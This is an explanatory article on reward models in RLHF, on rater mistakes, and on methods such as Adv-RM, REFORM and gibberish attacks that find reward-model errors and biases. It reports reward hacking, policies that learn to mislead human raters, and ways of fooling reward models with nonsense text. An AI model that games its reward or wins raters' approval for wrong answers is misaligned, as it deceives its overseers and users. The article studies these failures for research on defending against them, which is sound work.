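# Using language models to find adversarial examples for reward models, and the risk of amplifying raters' mistakes

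## Reward models, raters and the two gaps between a score and real quality

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much a human rater would like the answer. Companies that build chatbots use this number in place of the rater because training requires far more grades than people can give. The estimate is sometimes wrong. Developers can use language models to search for answers where it is wrong, have people check the results, and retrain the reward model on those cases. But raters also make mistakes, so a search for answers on which the reward model and the rater disagree will also find some where the rater is wrong, and retraining on those cases teaches the reward model the rater's mistake.

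### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model further so that its answers score well. In this last step, the language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers with a program instead of a reward model. They still use reward models for qualities such as tone, which are hard for a program to check.

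In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to read a Reddit post and pick the better of two short summaries. They published about 65,000 of these choices. Each choice gives a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the preferred one. Raters compare answers because people are poor at giving absolute grades. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that raters asked for a number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

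To get a score out of comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The reward model learns the strengths by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

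Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. $D$ is the collection of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss for that pair is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, whether or not the rater chose well, and does so most strongly where the model scored the rejected answer higher.

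The policy then learns to write answers that maximise

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gave to the same answer before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavy it is. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs about $2.3\beta$ points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained. A cheaper way to use the score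 is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest.

A reward model lets a policy train on many more samples than people have compared. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons for a summarising task and trained the policy on two million samples scored by the reward model.

### The two gaps

Three quantities need separate names. V is intended quality: how good an answer is by the standard that the rater was asked to apply, as judged with full information and care. H is the rater's verdict, mistakes included. R is the reward model's score. If all three are on one scale, then

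$$R - V = (R - H) + (H - V)$$

The left side is the reward model's total error, which is the sum of its failure to predict the rater, $R - H$, and the rater's own mistake, $H - V$. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. In practice, people therefore apply the identity to pairs of answers, and each letter stands for the margin of one answer over the other.

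Suppose that R, H and V all run from 0 to 10, and that the rater's instructions are to reward correct and direct answers. Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a model answers, "What a lovely question! Australia's capital is a city with a fascinating history." The answer names no city, so the rater gives it 1. The reward model gives it 8 because it has learned to score warm, fluent answers highly, since raters tend to prefer them. This answer shows the first gap, between R and H, but not the second, between H and V.

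Now suppose the answer is "Sydney" and the rater believes it, as did most of the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. The rater and the reward model both score it 9, but its intended quality is 0. In this case, called a shared error, there is only the second gap, and comparing R with H doesn't reveal it because they match.

The reward model can still be right when the rater holds a false belief. Suppose that most of the people who produced the training data knew the right answer, and that the same misinformed rater now grades "Canberra". The reward model gives it 10 and the rater gives it 1. The reward model's score is 9 points above the rater's, and the rater's score is 9 points below the answer's real quality, so the two gaps cancel and the reward model's score is correct.

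| Answer | R | H | V | R − H | H − V | R − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, names no city | 8 | 1 | 1 | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| "Sydney", most raters misinformed | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | +9 | +9 |
| "Canberra", only this rater misinformed | 10 | 1 | 10 | +9 | −9 | 0 |

A developer who sees only R and H cannot tell the friendly non-answer from "Canberra". Both have a high score and a low grade.

The first gap can be extreme in real systems. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. The main reward model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave the best strings an average of 43.78 points, against 17.48 for answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5, and all 800 strings outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random nonsense averaged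 −3.42, so the high scores depended on particular patterns that the search had found. Any reader can see that such text is worthless, so H and V agree and the whole error lies in R.

The second gap predates chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Human evaluators compared pairs of video clips and chose the better one. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, which improved H without changing the learning algorithm.

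Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but 71% of the sentences in them were copied whole from the post. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so the researchers suspected that some raters had used it as a shortcut. They concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their raters closely. Those raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This is good evidence that the gap between ratings and quality was smaller by the researchers' own standard, but it cannot reveal mistakes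 that raters and researchers both make.

Methods that compare several automatic judges also can't detect shared errors of this kind. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges carries information only about the errors peculiar to each judge.

### Reward hacking

A small gap on ordinary answers can become a large one once a policy trains on the score. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score through features that do not make the answer better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by comparing a proxy reward, which the policy maximises, with a true reward. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all possible policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two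 rewards gives every behaviour the same value. A useful reward model is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is how far a policy can optimise the score before the harm shows.

The drift penalty helps less than one might hope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports simulations in which a "gold" reward model stands in for true quality and the policy trains on a second model that imitates it. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although the paper warns that this result might be sensitive to the experimental settings. If the penalty mostly limits how far the policy moves, the obvious remedy is a better reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the reward model's vulnerability to adversarial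 inputs as one source of the problem, and argues that better reward models can in principle solve it.

A reward model that predicts raters perfectly closes the first gap, between its score and the raters' judgment, but leaves the second, between their judgment and real quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the same three-way division, with an "oracle" reward for real quality (V), a human reward for the raters' judgment (H) and a training reward for the reward model's score (R). They argue that the training reward inherits the weaknesses of the human reward. They gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and showed them a language model's choice and argument. The raters were wrong 40.8% of the time. After the language model had trained against a reward model built from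 public chatbot comparisons, they were wrong 48.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more often correct.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example for a reward model is an answer, or a pair of answers, that someone produces or picks expecting the reward model to score it wrongly. The term comes from work on image classifiers, in which an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that nobody would notice, but the classifier gives it a different label. If the original photograph shows a bus, "bus" is clearly still the correct label for the altered one.

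Neither half of that recipe carries over. The input to a reward model is a whole answer, and the attacker may write a new one from scratch, so there need be no original whose correct score the new text could borrow. Nor is there a formula for the right score of a piece of advice or a summary. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried two older attacks that make small changes to a text. One replaces words with synonyms and succeeded on 18.8% of their test prompts, and on none under a stricter criterion. The other alters the style and never succeeded. Part of their explanation is that such attacks were not designed for models that learn from pairs. Their own definition of success is about pairs:

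$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

A reward model makes an error when it scores $y_1$ above $y_2$ but the gold reward V, which stands for human values, ranks them the other way. Nobody can compute V outside simulations, so Bukharin and colleagues use human judges or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) instead. Their test for an error is therefore a test for disagreement with a fallible judge.

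### The 2016 proposal and the loop that came from it

The idea of searching for such cases goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems that predates RLHF for language models. In discussing reward hacking, they noted that the learning system searches for any way to exploit its reward function, which stays fixed. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that could search for situations that the system "claimed were high reward but that a human labels as low reward". They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them. They added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

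It was the first of ten suggestions and took up one paragraph. Amodei and colleagues did not build it, and Bukharin and colleagues noted nine years later that relying on human annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult. The wording covers only answers that the machine overrates, and it treats the human label as correct. By that criterion, "Canberra" in the example above would count as a catch. Yet the paper's next section, on supervision, describes the difference between H and V quite exactly. In its example, a robot cleans an office, and the paper contrasts whether the user seems happy on seeing the office with how happy the user would be after inspecting it in detail for a few hours.

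Put together with the ordinary pipeline, the proposal becomes a loop of four steps.

1. **Generate.** A language model writes or selects answers that the reward model probably misjudges. In the ordinary pipeline the pairs come from whatever the policy happens to produce, or, in OpenAI's robot experiments, from clips about which the system was most uncertain.
2. **Obtain a verdict.** A rater or an LLM judge compares the answers, or the developers assume that the suspicious answer is the worse one. The result is H, and any rater error enters here.
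3. **Retrain.** Developers add the new pairs to the old ones and fit the reward model again with the Bradley-Terry loss, which treats a mistaken label exactly as it treats a correct one.
4. **Optimise.** The policy trains on the new scores. Its answers shift, some of them into territory that no rater has yet seen, and the search starts again from there.

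## Generating responses that a reward model misjudges

The loop begins with answers that the reward model probably scores wrongly. Sampling ordinary answers finds these slowly, because a good reward model scores most of them sensibly, so researchers steer a language model towards the errors. They can get the reward model's score for any answer, but they can't compute the score the answer deserves. Every method therefore needs some other reason to believe that the answer is bad or good, and the methods differ mostly in where that reason comes from.

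### Language models that provoke failures in other models

These searches follow the approach of *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which targeted a chatbot rather than a reward model. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. Both the question-writer and the chatbot used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

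"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first prompted a question-writing model with only the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and sampled half a million questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies from the chatbot. The paper then used these results to generate better questions. One method put five earlier questions in the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and another fine-tuned the question-writing model on the questions that had drawn such replies. The last method trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with a classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive and a penalty for moving away from the model's initial behaviour. With a light penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply.

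However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The search had repeatedly exploited one weakness. A high success rate therefore shows that an attack is reliable, but the attack may still find few kinds of failure. With a somewhat heavier penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human attackers.

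The classifier also limits what such a search can find. If it misses some kind of offensive reply, the question-writer gets no reward for provoking one. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the project, told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that the classifier doesn't have to be good as long as it misses little, because people can check what it flags for false alarms. He also said that the team trained the question-writer with its existing code for learning from human preferences and changed little except the reward. A laboratory that can train a policy against a reward model therefore has most of what it needs to search for that reward model's errors. It still has to train the language model to write answers instead of questions, and to replace the classifier.

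### Adv-RM: two reward models that disagree

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, takes in a set of prompts, the reward model under attack ($R_1$), another reward model ($R_2$) and an ordinary chat model. It trains a copy of the chat model, called the adversarial policy, to write answers that $R_1$ scores high and $R_2$ scores low. They first rescale both reward models so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the adversarial policy then receives

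$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the chat model's ordinary answers to that prompt. An answer that does not beat this average is useless as an attack, so the constant $C$ is meant to give it a lower reward than any answer that does. The paper's appendix lists $C$ as −25, but the formula works as intended only if it subtracts 25 points, as the example below does.

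The number $\lambda$ sets how much a low score from $R_2$ counts. With $\lambda = 1$ the policy would maximise the plain difference $R_1 - R_2$. That difference is 2 when the scores are 4 and 2, and also when they are 1 and −1. In the first case both reward models rate the answer well above average and differ only over how good it is, so it is probably a good answer. To see what a larger $\lambda$ does, hold the difference fixed at $d$, so that $R_2 = R_1 - d$. Then

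$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = \lambda d - (\lambda - 1)R_1$$

When $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward falls if both scores rise by the same amount. Among answers with the same gap between the scores, the policy therefore gets the most reward for those that only just clear the threshold and that $R_2$ scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12. At 10, lowering $R_2$'s score by one point increases the reward as much as raising $R_1$'s by ten.

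Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", $T$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ is 10, and the adversarial policy writes four answers. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | $R_{\text{adv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4.4 |
| Correct, long, full of headings | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| The question repeated several times | 0.9 | −2.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
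| Random letters | −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | −26.5 |

Under the plain difference, the long correct answer would have the highest reward by a narrow margin. With $\lambda = 10$, the repeated question has the highest reward by a wide margin. The threshold is necessary because of responses like the random letters. Without it, their reward would be −1.5 + 30 = 28.5, the highest of the four, even though $R_1$ correctly scored them low. Because they don't meet the threshold, their reward is −1.5 − 25 = −26.5 instead.

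The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. The repeated question scores 31.7 points above its average and the random letters score 31.5 below theirs, so training makes answers like the repeated question more likely and answers like the random letters less likely. Over many prompts, the policy learns to produce answers that $R_1$ overrates and $R_2$ does not.

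A filter then keeps only the answers that exceed the threshold and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the chat model's ordinary answers. If ordinary answers to the sky question average −4 with a standard deviation of 8, the filter keeps the repeated question, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and drops the long correct answer, which is only 0.3 above. If the values follow a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass.

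Bukharin and colleagues had a good reason to set such a high threshold. In a simulation, they measured the correlation between a gold reward model's score and the disagreement between $R_1$ and $R_2$. It was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement barely predicted their quality, but −0.70 for the adversarial policy's answers. Disagreement between two reward models is therefore a good reason to suspect an answer only when it is extreme.

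#### Success rates in simulation

The gold model in these simulations was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. $R_1$ and $R_2$ were smaller models trained on its labels, and they differed only in the random order of their training data. The looser of two criteria for success required only that $R_1$ and the gold model rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. The stricter one required $R_1$ to score the adversarial answer above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On test prompts, Adv-RM met both criteria every time.

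The alternatives did far worse. Besides the synonym and style attacks already described, Bukharin and colleagues tried answers borrowed from other prompts, which failed both tests. They also trained an ordinary policy on $R_1$ for three times as long as was beneficial, hoping that reward hacking alone would reveal errors. The policy passed the looser test on 7.59% of prompts and the strict one on 1.34%. Many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so high scores alone are evidently a poor guide to a reward model's errors.

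Every part of the method mattered. On the training prompts, Adv-RM passed the strict test 92.91% of the time. The rate fell to 73.27% without the filter, to 16.41% without the unequal weights and to zero without the threshold.

#### Success rates against public reward models

The researchers then attacked three large reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, a public test. This time, $R_2$ was developed separately from $R_1$ instead of being its twin. Four people compared 50 samples from each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta, judged answers to a larger set of 128 prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge confirmed.

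| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek judge | Adv-RM, Llama judge | Best alternative, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

With so few samples, the human figures below 100% have a standard error of about five points, but the lead over the alternatives is far larger. Oddly, the Llama judge confirmed only 24% for Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool language-model judges too. It may also be partly because the judge and that reward model are both built on Llama.

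Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork sometimes worked a little on the other models, but attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. A developer therefore can't reuse old attacks and has to search for new ones for each new reward model. One search took about 12 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs.

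The main limitation of Adv-RM is that it treats a low score from $R_2$ as evidence of a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. If both reward models were trained on ratings from people who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, both might give "Sydney" a score of 2. With $\lambda$ at 10, that answer would get a reward of 2 − 20 = −18, and the policy would learn to avoid it. If only $R_2$ had been trained on the mistaken ratings, "Canberra" would get a high score from $R_1$ and a low one from $R_2$, and the filter might keep it as a successful attack. A rater's mistake can therefore affect the search even though no rater looks at the answer.

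### REFORM: steering an answer word by word

Adv-RM finds only answers that a reward model overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good answers that the reward model underrates. Their method, REFORM, needs no second reward model. It infers an answer's quality from the policy that wrote it, since a policy that has learned to give the answers raters prefer presumably gives good ones.

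The search starts from a preference pair, with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$. It looks for a new good answer $y'_+$ or a new bad answer $y'_-$ such that

$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x, y_+) < r(x, y'_-)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. In the first case a good answer scores below the original bad one. In the second, a bad answer scores above the original good one.

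To produce an underrated good answer, REFORM builds it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step the good policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of the five added in turn, and the search picks the token $v$ with the lowest value of

$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the token. Unlikely tokens have a strongly negative logarithm, so the second term raises their total and counts against them. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much fluency matters compared with a low score. One version of the paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang use a minus sign in a 2026 version, and this fits the stated aim of keeping the text coherent.

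In the paper's illustration, someone asks how to make a bomb, and the policy is generating a warning that this is dangerous. Suppose the policy gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6 and "DANGEROUS" a probability of 0.05, and the reward model scores the unfinished answer 1.5 with the normal spelling and −1.0 with the capitals. The search picks the word with the lower total. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the totals are 1.76 for the normal spelling and 0.50 for the capitals, so it picks the capitals. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, they are 2.27 and 3.49, so it picks the normal spelling. Both spellings mean the same thing, so the low score for the capitals exposes a fault in the reward model.

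Reward models learn from complete answers, so scoring an unfinished answer is an approximation. The exact method would average the score over every way the answer might continue, which would take far too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier experiments in which the score of a fragment worked well enough as a guide.

To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they reverse the procedure. They use a policy trained on the same preference pairs with the labels flipped, so it has learned to write the kind of answer raters rejected. This policy proposes five tokens, and the search picks the one with the highest $r + \alpha \log \pi$. The result should be a fluent bad answer with a high score.

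The search starts from only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They keep only the new answers that reverse the ranking.

#### Results for good and bad answers

Pathmanathan and Huang ran their experiments on two datasets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails from Peking University. They compared REFORM with two methods that don't depend on which reward model is being tested. One changes an answer at random, and the other asks a language model to improve or worsen a named attribute of the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang assessed how readable the new answers were, whether they still belonged to the right class (good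 or bad), and how often the reward model misjudged them.

REFORM was clearly better at finding good answers that the reward model underrated, while both alternatives largely failed to find any. All three methods found bad answers that it overrated, with comparable results, but REFORM left more prompts without a successful example. Letting the policy propose ten or more tokens at each step found more overrated bad answers but made the text harder to read, so the researchers kept it at five.

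This difference between the classes is the best argument for using the reward model's own scores to guide the search. A general-purpose rewrite can happen to produce a bad answer that scores too high, but good answers that score too low seem to depend more on the quirks of the particular model. In the 2026 version, Pathmanathan and Huang add another example of a model-specific weakness. Without being told to try other languages, the search exploited a flaw in how reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen score mixed-language responses, but it did not do this with those built on Mistral.

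The published examples also show how much REFORM depends on its assumption about the policy. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The answer that raters preferred suggests glitter and confetti, and the reward model scores it 3.23. The rejected answer suggests cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.73. REFORM's new "good" answer is a rambling refusal with several garbled words, and scores −3.56.

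It is certainly less harmful than the cat litter, but it also refuses a fairly innocent request in broken English, and a rater who cared about helpfulness could reasonably score it low. The language models that checked the class of the new answers graded only harmfulness, so their check would not have caught this. Whether the reward model made an error depends on the standard raters were supposed to apply.

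In one example of an overrated bad answer, the reward model gives 6.03 to badly misspelled advice on stealing personal data and 3.38 to the answer that raters preferred. The reward model is wrong to score the misspelled version so high, but the preferred answer also tells the user how to steal the data, using phishing and malware. The pair therefore does not contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, and REFORM inherits such flaws from the original labels.

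### Nonsense that scores highly

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the text be readable. They needed neither a second reward model nor an assumption about a policy to show that the reward model was wrong, because a string of nonsense is clearly a bad answer. It was hard to get a language model to write the right kind of nonsense, since it has learned to write sentences.

A language model outputs a series of numbers, each of which stands for a token, and a lookup table turns the numbers into text. Zhang and colleagues' solution was to use the wrong table. In one version, they read a Qwen model's numbers with a Llama model's table. In another, they shuffled a model's own table once and kept it shuffled throughout. Either way, a sensible reply came out as fragments of many languages and computer code. They gave this text to the reward model and used its score to train the language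 model by reinforcement learning, with no penalty for drift.

The attack targeted two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, with eight strings for each of 100 test prompts. The table gives the average scores and, in brackets, the share of strings that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
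| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Attack with another model's table | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack with a shuffled table | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

The shuffled table alone rarely produces high scores. Before training, its strings averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, and only about 1% of them outscored GPT-5's responses. The search found high-scoring patterns by trial and error, using only the scores. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning string repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of other languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

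The scores unexpectedly depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut some of the strings short, the first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7 points, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30. The high score therefore doesn't come from a few words near the start, and a developer who tested only short samples of such text would have missed the problem.

How much this matters in practice depends on the drift penalty. Suppose a policy learned to produce one of these strings with near certainty, having given each token a probability of 1 in 1,000 before training. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so over 2,048 tokens the penalty would be roughly 14,000 times $\beta$. Even with $\beta$ as low as 0.01, that is about 140 points, while the string scores only 26 points above GPT-5's average. An ordinary training run with such a penalty would probably never learn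 to produce the string, but a run without one could. The result also shows that first place on a public test is weak evidence of how a reward model treats text unlike the test's.

### Easy and hard cases for a rater

Gibberish is easy for raters to judge, since anyone can see that a list of programming terms isn't a story about a dog. Most of the weaknesses that Adv-RM found are nearly as easy to spot. For example, a person needs no special knowledge to notice that an answer only repeats the question. Training on cases like these is therefore unlikely to teach the reward model a rater's mistake.

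Fluent answers with a small error are much harder to judge correctly. A model asked for Australia's capital might reply that it is Canberra, a site chosen in 1927 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Only the date is wrong. The government chose the site in 1908, and Parliament moved there in 1927. A reward model that rewards confident detail would score the reply highly, and so would a rater who checked the city but not the date.

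The searches described here are not well suited to finding such answers. Adv-RM keeps an answer only if $R_2$ scores it much lower than $R_1$ does, and a second reward model trained on similar ratings would probably also fail to penalize the wrong date. If REFORM's good policy wrote the wrong date and the reward model correctly marked the answer down for it, the search would record the answer as good but underrated.

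Ordinary training can produce persuasive wrong answers even when nobody is searching for them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward model became better at convincing raters, but its answers became hardly any more accurate. A developer would most like to find these errors, since users are likely to believe them too. Quick human verdicts are also least reliable for these errors. In the Canberra example, the rater would have to look up the date.

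## Finding a reward model's biases and stating them in words

Searches such as Adv-RM and REFORM produce a collection of misjudged answers, and someone still has to work out what those answers have in common. Other searches produce a general statement about the reward model, such as "it gives higher scores to answers with redundant spaces between the words". Researchers call such a tendency a bias if it is consistent and undesirable.

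### How the search works

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for biases that uses only the reward model's scores. Each candidate bias starts as an "attribute", a short description of a feature that a text either has or lacks, such as ending with "Hope this helps!"

To test an attribute, a language model takes an ordinary answer and makes the smallest edit that adds it. This gives two answers that should differ in nothing else. The reward model scores both, and an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. Over many prompts, this yields two numbers:

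$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y_{A=1}, y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $y_{A=1}$ is the version with attribute $A$ and $y_{A=0}$ is the version without it. $R(A)$ is the average number of points the attribute adds to the score. Inside the second average, $J$ is 1 if the judge picks the version with the attribute, 0 if it picks the other, and 0.5 for a tie, so $J(A)$ is the attribute's win rate. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if $R(A)$ is above 0 and $J(A)$ is below 0.5.

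The search for attributes has four steps.

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Wang and colleagues turned the scale upside down before showing it the scores, so that it would look for faults. They also didn't mention reward models, because it might then have listed biases it knew from its training.
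2. **Test.** The search measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for every attribute on a small batch of prompts.
3. **Select.** It discards some of the attributes with the lowest $R(A)$ and some with the highest $J(A)$. From the rest, it keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search tests them along with the survivors.

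After five rounds of testing, at most ten attributes per topic remained. Wang and colleagues then tested these on new prompts, using language models from three companies as editors so that one editor's habits alone could not create a bias. Finally, they removed by hand any duplicates and any attributes they didn't consider undesirable.

The redundant spaces show why the repeated variation matters. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, and repeated variation on that error led to the redundant spaces.

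| Round | Attribute | Points added, $R(A)$ | Judge's win rate, $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The typing errors and repeated words both lowered the score, so they were not biases. They probably survived because the judge almost never picked them, which put them on or near the frontier. None of the original answers in the final test had triple spaces, so nobody could have found this bias just by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

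### Biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Meta's Llama that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They wrote 20 topics, and language models turned each topic into a set of prompts. Seventeen candidate biases from seven of the topics reached a final test on unseen prompts. Ten of them passed for both the reward model and the judge.

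| Topic | Attributes that raised the score but that the judge rejected |
|---|---|
| Made-up events | A short quotation from a named official or agency, with no source |
| The chatbot's own consciousness | Explanations in brackets after technical terms; a claim to learn continuously |
| Political events and figures | An opening promise of objective, unbiased analysis; three spaces between words |
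| A conspiracy theory that the user believes | Praise for the user's vigilance; encouragement to gather evidence; a suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed |
| Help with unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour; a description of mistakes that get people caught |

Some of these biases are plainly faults. When a user asked how to sneak into a sold-out concert, the original answer was a one-line refusal. The edited version also refused, but added that people tend to get caught when they look nervous or carry mismatched identification, which is useful advice for someone trying to sneak in.

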